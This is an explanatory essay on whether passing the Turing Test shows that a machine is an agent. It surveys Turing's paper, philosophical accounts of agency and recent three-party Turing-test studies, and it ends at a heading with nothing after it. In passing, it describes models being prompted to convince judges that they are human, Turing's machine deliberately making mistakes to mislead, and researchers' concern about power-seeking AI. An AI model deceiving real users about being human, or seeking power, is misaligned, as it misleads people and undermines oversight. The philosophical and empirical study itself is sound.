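# Does passing the Turing Test show that a machine is an agent?

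## Turing's test and the separate question of agency

The Turing Test is a text conversation in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The machine passes if the judge cannot do so reliably. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to address the question of whether machines can think, and called it the imitation game. For decades it remained mainly a thought experiment, though contests were occasionally held. But judges in controlled tests have now taken large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for humans. The same models also write code, pass professional exams and play games.

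People who accept all of these results still disagree about whether such a model has agency, the capacity to act rather than merely produce effects. When a chatbot drafts a contract or turns down a request, some see a system acting, and others see a tool producing an effect for its user. The philosopher Hong Yu Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), divides people in this debate into sceptics and believers. Sceptics think talk of AI doing things is a manner of speaking, like saying that volcanoes destroy villages or that detergent cleans stains. The believers include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents, a premise that Wong calls "entirely undefended".

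Turing designed his test for a different question from the one that divides the two camps. The part of his paper that comes closest to agency has little to do with the test.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game played without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must then say which is the man. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C, probably best by telling the truth. The replies are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that C cannot identify the players by voice. Turing then put a machine in A's place and asked whether C would answer wrongly as often as before. In the version most people now know, B is a human being and C has to identify the computer.

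Turing meant this new question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also did not want to start from definitions. If ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think", he remarked, a Gallup poll could settle the matter, which he considered absurd.

Players in Turing's game act only by typing. This separates physical from intellectual capacities, so a machine does not lose because it lacks human skin, but it also limits what the game can reveal about action. Players may boast of their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

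Turing's sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the imagined player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator. Such an error would look like human carelessness but would result from a programmer's decision.

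Turing also made a forecast about the game, which readers have often mistaken for its rules. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly. Guessing alone would give 50 per cent, so the forecast is compatible with a machine that interrogators still identify correctly in seven games out of ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the five minutes as adjustable parameters of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. The confusion led people to claim in 2014 that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed, because it had fooled 33 per cent of the judges in one small competition.

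According to the entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing set neither a duration nor a number of games, and scholars still disagree on the scoring. Some take the 70 per cent figure as the standard. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator, or compare the interrogator's errors with those in the man-and-woman game. Turing's forecasts also varied. In a 1951 BBC lecture, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was answering. In 1952 he said it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass the unrestricted test. Melanie Mitchell, a complexity researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Beyond Turing* (Communications of the ACM) that he never meant to define a precise test, only to offer a way of picturing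 what machine intelligence might look like. Her reading would explain why he set no pass mark, but it is hard to reconcile with his text, where he speaks of a criterion and imagines compiling statistics on how often interrogators get it right.

### A criterion for thinking

Turing's criterion was for thinking. On the Open Encyclopedia's reading, he held that doing well in the game is sufficient but not necessary for thinking, so a machine might think and still play badly. He does not require that the machine have aims, or that its replies count as its own actions. His paper includes "have initiative" in a list of things that people say no machine will ever do. Turing responds individually to several items on that list, including making mistakes and enjoying strawberries and cream, but not to initiative.

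Wong nevertheless thinks that the test can serve as a test of agency. He argues that thinking is itself a form of agency, so a system that can think can ordinarily also act. If passing the test showed that a machine can think, it would therefore also show that the machine is an agent. He even considers human-like conversation more than an agent needs, since many animals act but none can hold a conversation.

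The argument depends on the claim that passing the test shows thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a machine that repeatedly survived questioning by informed judges would give us at least a prima facie reason to credit it with intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that an imaginary machine could pass without thinking, by looking up its replies in a vast table. Some theorists answer that no such table could pass the test in the actual world. If they are right and passing does show thought, the agency that follows is the kind involved in working through a problem, which a person can do entirely at someone else's request and for someone else's purposes. Whether the system has purposes of its own remains open, and Wong himself does not ultimately rest the case for agency on behaviour alone.

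### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Turing comes closest to addressing agency when he discusses Ada Lovelace. More than a century earlier, she had written a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that holds for all computers, then anything a machine appears to do is really an action of the people who gave it its orders.

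Turing first recast the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him all the time. He admitted that this was because he calculated in a hurry, forgot which assumptions he had made, and then got a result he did not expect. He thought the objection rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make, which is to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He expected his critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative act by the observer and was no credit to the machine. He answered that surprise requires such an act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine.

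Turing's reply answers the version of Lovelace's objection that says machines cannot surprise us. It gives much less support to the claim that machines can be agents, because surprise depends on what the observer failed to foresee, and the weather can surprise a forecaster without acting. The paper's last section, on learning machines, is more relevant to agency. There Turing compared Lovelace's machine to a piano string, which sounds when the hammer strikes it and then falls silent, and to an atomic pile below critical size, in which the disturbance from each incoming neutron dies away. In a larger pile the disturbance grows. He suggested that a few human minds are like the larger pile, producing a whole theory from one idea, and asked whether a machine could be too. He described these comparisons as "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim that they proved anything.

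Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through reward signals, which make the machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to them, and punishment signals, which make it less likely to. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would seem strange to say that a machine does only what we know how to order. He also foresaw that the machine might produce some of its own imperatives. His examples, such as not using a slower procedure when a quicker one is known, concern how to do tasks that the teacher still sets.

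Turing made the point more exactly in the 1951 lecture. He granted that a machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he said we need not understand what our orders will lead to, just as a gardener need not understand germination. If a program did something interesting and unanticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. He therefore dropped the "know how" from Lovelace's sentence but kept the "order". On this view, a machine may originate a result even though its goal comes from someone else, and believers and sceptics about machine agency disagree about whether such a machine is an agent.

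In the same lecture, Turing made an admission that counts against relying on imitation. He observed that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. Our feeling of free will might be an illusion, he suggested, or we might have free will that doesn't show in our behaviour. In the second case, even a perfect imitation would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between the two possibilities.

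### How a language model produces text

Turing's child machine has much in common with the language models now in dispute. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities. The input text, called the prompt, includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and any instructions the operator has placed before them. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The train to Leeds leaves at", the tokens for times of day get high probabilities and "marmalade" gets a probability near zero. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. In the basic procedure, the model runs once for each token in the reply.

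Turing described a simple version of the picking step. He wrote that a digital computer could imitate an analogue machine that computes π slightly inexactly by choosing at random among nearby values, giving 3.14 with a probability of 0.55, 3.15 with a probability of 0.19, and so on.

The model's probabilities come from training. Developers run huge quantities of text through the model, compare its predictions with the token that came next, and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including rude or useless text, so developers add training by reward. Wong describes the form used for ChatGPT, reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kinds of replies they favour more likely. This is close to what Turing had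 in mind, and he noted that his reward and punishment signals "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". It is harder to say whether such signals give the machine goals. Wong grants that reinforcement learning appears to show that a system has its own goals in some sense, because it makes outputs sensitive to their effects, but it was people who decided what to reward.

A model on its own behaves much like the piano string, computing a reply when a prompt arrives and then stopping. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. If a user asks for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday, the scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as a web search. The model produces text that specifies a tool and what to look up. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again,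 repeating this until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. One sentence from the user can set off hundreds of steps that nobody spelled out. From outside, this looks rather like Turing's larger pile, although a loop in ordinary code keeps it going. Anyone who calls "it" an agent therefore has to say whether they mean the model, one running copy of it, or the model with its scaffold.

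### What a sat-nav can do, and what it wants

A car's sat-nav can find a good route across a country in seconds and work out a new one each time the driver departs from it, but nobody concludes that it wants to reach the destination. Finding routes is a capability, something a system can do when given a task. Agency is a separate matter, and live traffic data or a better map would not bring anyone closer to ascribing it to a sat-nav. An exam score likewise mainly shows how well a system does a task someone has set it. Capabilities may still be a clue to agency. Wong suggests looking for agency through reasoning and abstraction, since humans exercise a mental kind of agency when they reason, but a high score is evidence of agency only if some such argument links the two.

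The sat-nav's behaviour does not make it obvious that it wants nothing. Someone who knew nothing of electronics could take wrong turnings on purpose and note that every new route ends at the same place. This is behavioural evidence, which comes from what a system does, and in this case it resembles determination. Architectural evidence comes from how a system is built, trained and run. The sat-nav contains a map of junctions and roads, a travel time for each road, a search procedure that looks for the smallest total, and a destination that the driver typed in. The apparent determination depends on that destination and disappears if it is deleted.

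Wong likens the student of behaviour to a field biologist who meets an unknown species, and the student of architecture to a physiologist. The field biologist's usual error is over-attribution, the human tendency to see agency where there is none. In a well-known 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people ascribe agency even to geometric figures moving on a flat surface. The physiologist is more likely to treat humans and animals as the model and rule out anything built differently. Some philosophers think behaviour is enough, and on the behaviourist reading of Turing, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. Wong answers that if we found no plausible architectural grounds for calling a system an agent, we would stop calling it one, however well it behaved.

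The sat-nav example supports his claim, but it is an easy case because a technician can point to the line of code that holds the destination. Wong observes that we understand how ChatGPT is trained, but not quite how that training produces the abilities we see.

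## Deciding which sense of agency is claimed

Two people can agree on everything a thermostat does and how it works, yet disagree about whether it is an agent, because one uses the word for anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them, while the other reserves it for beings that act for reasons. No experiment on the thermostat could settle this, since their disagreement is about what "agent" means. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium about AI and philosophy, finds a similar tension between the two fields. AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Anyone who wants to test a system for agency therefore has to say first which sense of agency they are testing for.

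### Whether a system can act, and whether it just did

Wong separates the problem of agenthood, which is whether a system can act at all, from the problem of action, which is whether a given stretch of behaviour exercises the system's agency or just happens to it. A woman may raise her hand to greet a friend, or her hand may rise because a researcher has sent a magnetic pulse into her brain. She is an agent in both cases, but only the greeting is an action. The same contrast applies to thinking, since she may reason her way to a solution or have it come to her while her mind wanders.

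Philosophers have worked almost entirely on the problem of action because they took their examples from healthy adults, whose agenthood nobody seriously doubted. The agenthood of infants, insects and machines is in doubt, and Wong argues that in such cases we must settle whether a system is an agent before asking which of the things it does are actions, because only agents perform actions. We can easily tell a printer printing a page from a printer jamming, but that does not make the printing an action.

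We can't settle whether something is an agent entirely in advance, though. Wong accepts that we need some idea of what would count as action across much of a system's core behaviour. A single striking episode is therefore a poor place to start. He also says that we often feel more certain that something is an agent than that any particular movement it made was an action. That confidence should not count for much, because people readily see agency in moving geometric figures.

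### The looser senses

The loosest sense in common use comes from engineering. In an early edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, such as motors. The 2020 edition adds that an agent implements a function that maps sequences of percepts (inputs from its sensors) to actions. A thermostat implements a very simple function of this kind. Showing that a system's inputs affect its outputs is enough to show that it is an agent in this sense. For a thermostat, one can do this by warming it with a hairdryer and checking that it switches the heating off. Engineers find the definition useful because they can describe simple reactive devices, planners and learning systems in the same terms.

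In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object that definitions of this kind use words like "perceive" and "act" without explaining them, which doesn't help someone who doubts that a thermostat acts. They find the same problem in more demanding definitions. After reviewing many definitions in 1996, Franklin and Graesser required an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", but the dispute is over whether a machine's agenda is its own.

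The philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of agency requires more than inputs and outputs, but it does not require a mind. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) presents recent AI systems as agents that lack intelligence. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) summarises the criteria for artificial agents that Floridi and Sanders proposed in 2004. The system and its environment must affect each other (interactivity), and the system must function without direct external control (autonomy) and learn from past interactions (adaptability). Autonomy here means little more than running unattended. In the strict sense, it means acting on norms or goals that arise from the system itself and not from its designers or users. A machine that runs unattended for years on a goal someone gave it is autonomous only in the weaker sense.

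Records of a machine running unattended and performing better with experience would be evidence for agency in Floridi's sense. Wissuchek and Zschech like this approach because they can assess what a system does without first deciding whether it has beliefs and desires. However, the criteria may be too easy to meet. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that the tentacles of an octopus meet all of them, so anyone who considers a tentacle only part of an agent needs a further condition. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, doubts that the learning belongs to the system, since engineers at wealthy firms constantly monitor and direct it. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, proposes a narrower sense, in which an agent is something that things can be "up to". This excludes a thermostat, because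 whether the heating comes on is not up to it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether we need to attribute beliefs and desires to a system to make sense of its behaviour. Wong explains this idea using three stances. From the physical stance, we can calculate when a thermostat's circuit will close. From the design stance, we can predict that the thermostat will regulate a room's temperature, because it was built to do so. From the intentional stance, we attribute perceptions, beliefs and wants. If we know that Krisztina likes Handel, we can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera puts on *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her brain. For Dennett, a system is an agent if the intentional stance captures patterns in its behaviour that the other stances miss. He thinks that even a Martian who could calculate everything from physics would miss these patterns.

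Building on Dennett, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that we can sometimes understand a chess program better by supposing that it wants to capture the opponent's queen. We gain nothing by supposing that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. Evidence for agency in Dennett's sense is therefore a gain in prediction or explanation, and researchers have also tried to measure this gain formally. One difficulty is that the gain seems to depend on the observer. A passenger predicts a sat-nav's directions well by supposing that it wants to reach Leeds, but the technician who wrote its search procedure hardly needs to suppose this. Dung answers that the patterns in a system's behaviour are objective, and that supposing the system wants something only helps us to notice them.

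### Acting for reasons

Most philosophers of action have wanted more than a useful way of predicting behaviour. As Wong explains it, Elizabeth Anscombe held in *Intention* (1957) that people act intentionally exactly when they can say, from their own point of view, why they acted. A man who goes upstairs for his glasses need not have rehearsed this reason, but he can give it if asked. Donald Davidson added that the man's wanting his glasses and his believing that they are upstairs together cause him to go there. Since people can make up reasons afterwards, an answer to "Why?" is only part of the evidence. On Davidson's account, an assessor also needs grounds for thinking that the stated reason caused the behaviour.

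This sense fits the people we praise, blame and argue with, but it leaves out most animals and perhaps infants. The prevailing view used to be that action requires reason and reason requires language. Wong calls it chauvinistic to expect every agent to meet the conditions of healthy adult agency.

Patrick Butlin, whose work Dung discusses, reads "acting for reasons" more generously. He considers machines that learn through rewards and also build a model of their environment. Such a machine chooses what to do by representing which states are likely to follow from which actions and how valuable those states are. Butlin concludes that it acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and therefore acts for reasons. Dung thinks this shows only that the machine pursues goals in a sophisticated way. On his proposal, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can also reflect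 on its reasons as reasons, and then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some less demanding way. The two philosophers could agree completely about how such a machine works and still disagree about whether representing a consideration is enough or the machine must also recognise it as a reason.

### Agents without reasons

Tyler Burge keeps the distinction between acting and being moved, but drops the requirement that an agent act for reasons. He thinks even some single-celled organisms act. In what he calls primitive agency, the behaviour comes from the whole organism, coordinated by its central capacities, and not purely from a sub-system. Physiologists similarly distinguish flexible, goal-directed action, which the central nervous system controls, from inflexible reflexes such as the knee jerk. To find out whether a movement is an action in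 Burge's sense, one would trace what controls it. Wong thinks this account could allow for artificial agency, because primitive action need not involve a mind, although Burge himself writes about organisms.

Barandiaran and colleagues begin with simple organisms too, but they also consider where an organism's goals come from. Informally, they describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. They derive three conditions from this description, and their model case is a bacterium swimming towards food.

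Suppose the food is sugar, and the water contains more of it in one direction. The bacterium swims by rotating its flagella, which are thin filaments. As it moves, it detects only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling, not its own position. These changes in concentration affect how often the flagella reverse their rotation. Over time, the bacterium tends to end up where there is more sugar.

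The individuality condition is that a system must create the boundary between itself and its surroundings. The bacterium's chemical reactions build and repair the membrane that holds them together. A gas is bounded only by its container, and a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

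The interactional asymmetry condition requires a system to be an active source of its interactions with its environment. This is difficult to define. Agents often supply the energy for their actions, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Statistics on which changes come first are not enough to identify the active source either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way after the first split second.

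Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent modulates its interaction with its environment. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the conditions under which they interact. Each affects the other, so dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), where F and G depend on Q. This relation is symmetrical until we add a third equation, Δp = H(S), in which p is some part of Q. For a limited time, the system's state changes the conditions of the interaction in a way that the environment typically does not. The diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. The bacterium makes a much smaller change of this kind when it alters how its flagella turn. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that their account of modulation is incomplete.

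The normativity condition requires a system to regulate its interaction with its environment according to a norm that it generates itself and can meet or fail to meet. A planet does not satisfy this condition, because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in that person, but they are not actions because they are not regulated by any norm of hers. A bacterium consists of reactions that need sugar to continue, so swimming away from sugar is a failure for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer thinks. A thermostat can also fail, but only by the standard of the person who set the temperature.

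None of these conditions is enough without the others. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's own need, but the mother drives the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition combines the conditions and applies to a system in a particular interaction with its environment. The system must be a network of processes that would each run down in isolation, and each process must depend on at least one other and help sustain at least one other. The system must also alter the interaction in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Because the definition concerns particular interactions, it bears on both of Wong's problems. The person with Parkinson's disease can be an agent in crossing the room but not in trembling as she crosses.

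The definition does not require metabolism. The processes could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits, so agents need not be alive, and Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) have since applied the conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency*. The evidence has to come mainly from a system's internal organisation, because behaviour alone gives much weaker support. The argument that this is the right sense of agency rests partly on intuition. Barandiaran and colleagues find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all the conditions and is not an agent. A philosopher who starts from human action may not share that difficulty, since a bacterium can meet the conditions without knowing what it is doing.

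### Dimensions and degrees

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, suggests giving up the search for a canonical definition of agency and thinking of it as several dimensions, each more or less developed. Dung proposes five. Goal-directedness is seeking certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them against disturbance. Autonomy, in his sense, is the ability to start behaving without prompting and, at a higher level, to rely more on learning than on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, and he counts it only if the system has learned that one thing is useful for getting another. Intentionality is acting for reasons.

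Each dimension has its own levels. A system with only habitual control learns which actions tend to bring reward in which situations. A system with goal-directed control represents outcomes and their value separately from the actions that lead to them, and uses both to calculate what to do. If an outcome loses its value, a goal-directed system can change its behavior at once, while a habitual one may keep acting as before for some time.

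Dung can thus describe differences that a yes-or-no answer would hide. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has very little efficacy but scores high on every other dimension. Dung accepts the uncomfortable result that her agency is "diminished". On his account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Some systems therefore cannot be ranked against each other, such as a chess engine that has learned to plan and a bacterium that needs nobody to switch it on. Dung still requires a system to be minimally goal-directed to count as an agent at all.

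Wissuchek and Zschech grade AI systems on eight dimensions, from 0 for non-agentic to 3 for a speculative level resembling general intelligence. They call the first four, reasoning, knowledge scope, self-improvement and alignment with norms, cognitive agency. They call the other four, perception, interactivity, mode of operation and use of context, environmental agency. A system rates high on either kind of agency if its four scores total at least 6 out of 12. They used an AI research tool to check the scheme against 43 systems and verified its work themselves. They added alignment with norms at the tool's suggestion.

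The scheme is useful for comparing products, but a high total is weak evidence of agency in any stricter sense. A system gains points for broad knowledge, which is a capability. Wissuchek and Zschech also take the word "normativity" from the 2009 definition and use it for behaviour guided by specific goals, even if people set those goals. Their usage drops the requirement that the system generate its own norms, which was the hardest part of the original condition to satisfy.

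Grading agency also leaves open where to draw a line, and people deciding how to treat a system often need one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets a minimum for agency and allows degrees above it. On this account, a system is not an agent, however capable it is, unless it has at least some perception, intent, constraint on what it may do, feedback, and capacity to weigh what matters in the situation. The proposal comes from an AI company and is purely theoretical, and somebody still has to decide how much of each element is enough.

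### Four cases compared

These definitions classify a thermostat, a chess engine, a bacterium and an adult human differently. Several of the classifications of the thermostat and the chess engine are inferences from the definitions, since the sources mostly discuss other examples.

| Sense of agency | Thermostat | Chess engine | Bacterium | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering sense | Yes: temperature in, switching out | Yes: position in, move out | Yes: concentration in, swimming out | Yes |
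| Agency without intelligence | No: an ordinary one does not learn | Only if it learns from its games | Doubtful: it adjusts to recent changes, which may not be learning | Yes |
| Intentional stance | Borderline: the design stance seems to be enough | Yes: supposing that it wants the queen helps | Yes, minimally: it reliably avoids harmful stimuli | Yes |
| Acting for reasons | No | No, on the demanding reading | No | Yes |
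| Primitive agency | No: not an organism | No: not an organism | Yes, if the whole cell coordinates the movement | Yes, but not in a knee jerk |
| Individuality, asymmetry and normativity | No: the user sets the norm | No: the designers set the goal | Yes | Yes, but not in a tremor |
| Profile on five dimensions | At most minimal goal-directedness | Goal-directedness, and planning if it has learned to plan | Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy | All five, usually at a high level |

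Only the adult human is an agent on every definition, which may be why philosophers who studied adult humans felt little need to choose between definitions. The stricter definitions can't be ranked on a single scale, because acting for reasons requires a certain kind of thought, while the 2009 conditions restrict where goals come from. The bacterium meets the 2009 conditions without having any reasons. A machine might one day reflect on its reasons and endorse them while people maintain its hardware and set its goal.

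### Choosing a sense for a purpose

To deserve blame, a system must be an agent in the sense that involves reasons, but that is not enough. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish moral agency from both basic and autonomous agency. Dung describes moral agency as acting on moral reasons, which agency in general does not require. We can often decide who must answer for a system's behaviour without settling whether the system itself can deserve blame. Ferreira assigns that responsibility by mandate, a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf. While a mandate is in force, the person or organisation that the system acts for is answerable. Otherwise, the owner is.

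For safety, the origin of a goal matters much less, because a system that competently pursues a harmful goal is dangerous even if the goal came from a user. Dung regards minimal goal-directedness as necessary for power-seeking, the accumulation of resources and influence that many researchers fear from advanced AI. He thinks efficacy, planning and autonomy in his sense would each make power-seeking more dangerous. He is unsure about acting for reasons, since a system that could revise its goals might be harder to predict but might also be less inclined to seek power. Goal-directedness alone is not alarming. According to *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, content recommenders and GPS navigation systems are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves. A system that scores low on every dimension is not necessarily safe either, because people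 can still use it as a tool to do harm.

A being has moral standing if it counts for its own sake. On the dominant view, this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, which none of these definitions requires. Some philosophers are sympathetic to the view that a form of agency could be enough without sentience. Dung does not commit himself, but he thinks minimal goal-directedness would be too little, because a system can have goals that don't matter to it in the relevant way. He takes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch the suggestion that a being's interests count morally if it can reflect on them and endorse them. If so, the sense of agency to test for would be acting for reasons. The 2009 conditions describe a system that has to keep itself going and so has something to lose, but anyone who grants moral standing on that basis will have to grant it to bacteria.

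## Reading a Turing Test pass

A Turing Test result is the percentage of games in which interrogators, judging by conversation, took the machine for the person. Most of the senses of agency that philosophers use have little to do with conversation, so anyone who takes a pass as evidence of agency needs an argument that talking like a person is evidence of being able to act. They also need to know how reliable the percentage is.

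### The three-party experiments

The main evidence for a pass is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a study by two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego. Each interrogator questioned a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was the person. The study circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026.

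Some earlier studies used an easier version with a single hidden player. In one of them, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. But as Wong points out, they judged real people to be human 67 per cent of the time, so the model was still less convincing than the people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing worried in 1952 that interrogators in this version might call every hidden player a machine for fear of embarrassment. Neither problem arises when the interrogator questions both players and knows that exactly one is a machine.

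Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and, as a replication, 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with the human witness and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. The typical conversation had eight messages, so an interrogator sent each witness about four. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that speed would not give it away.

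The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, such as turning a user's statement back into a question. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two prompts. The basic prompt explained the game, gave the model some recent news and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the ones that did best.

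They later ran a third study with 205 Prolific participants and fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not run |
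| GPT-5, persona | not run | not run | not run | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not run |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not run |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not run |

### How firm the 73 per cent is

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of its 254 games, or 72.8 per cent. The standard error of a proportion p over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.728 × 0.272 / 254), or about 0.028. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 67 to 78 per cent. The formula is for independent games, and these were nearly independent because no interrogator was paired with this system more than once.

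The interval lies well above 50 per cent, so the interrogators weren't guessing. They noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but misread it. An interrogator who always rejected the witness who seemed more human would have been right in 73 per cent of these games. One could therefore say that GPT-4.5 failed a test of indistinguishability because it was judged human too often. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can seem more human than most of them, just as it might write better poems.

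LLaMa fits the word "indistinguishable" better. It won 139 of 247 games, and the same calculation gives an interval from about 50 to 62 per cent. However, those games combine results from two groups. The undergraduates identified LLaMa slightly more often than not, but it usually fooled the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus.

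Bored participants clicking at random would also produce a result near 50 per cent. The experiment included ELIZA to rule this out. Interrogators identified it as a machine in 77 per cent of the five-minute games and 83 per cent of the longer ones, so they were paying enough attention to spot a weak machine.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which interrogators and witnesses met. It does not cover other prompts, more suspicious judges, or the same judges after another year of using chatbots. Jones and Bergen say the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit the interrogator's idea of an AI, and those ideas can change quickly.

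### A model that interrogators nearly always caught

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They invited people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand into separate rooms and let interrogators take as long as they liked. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo.

They also ran Turing's man-and-woman game. Interrogators got only 16 of these 37 games right, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo did very badly compared with the men, which is the comparison Turing had proposed. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent and GPT-5's 59 per cent are both higher than the men's score, but the players were different. With only 37 games, the men's true rate could also be anywhere from about 41 to 72 per cent.

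Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but their data give this explanation little support. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide about the machine. Only four decided within five minutes, and all four were correct. Game length did not predict whether an interrogator was right, but interrogators made only one mistake in the machine games, so there was very little variation for it to explain.

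The fifteen-minute games in San Diego are a better check. Temtsin and colleagues note that the win rate fell from 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 to 59 per cent for GPT-5, but the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same persona against Prolific participants in both studies, and its win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent. With about 150 games in each study, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. Longer games may therefore help interrogators somewhat, but LLaMa still won more than half of them.

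The model and the prompt are likelier explanations. *A Rigorous Turing Test* appeared in August 2026 and calls GPT-4-Turbo state of the art, although the model was several generations old by then. Even its successor, GPT-4o, lost 79 per cent of its games in San Diego, though it had no persona there. The New Zealand prompt told the model to be a student at the university, but also to use formal language, reply in no more than two sentences, ask few questions back and make frequent grammatical errors. Formal language with grammatical mistakes is an odd way for a student to chat. The San Diego figures make it hard to believe that the result would hold for later models with a better prompt, though Temtsin and colleagues think it may hold for other language models.

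The two studies differ in model, prompt, time limit and setting, so comparing them can't show how much each one mattered. Jones and Bergen's own comparison shows that the prompt can matter a great deal, because adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate. The test therefore assesses a model together with its prompt. This affects the unit of assessment, the thing whose agency one is judging. Someone who calls GPT-4.5 an agent because it passed has to explain why the version without the persona, which failed, should also count as one.

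### From passing to acting

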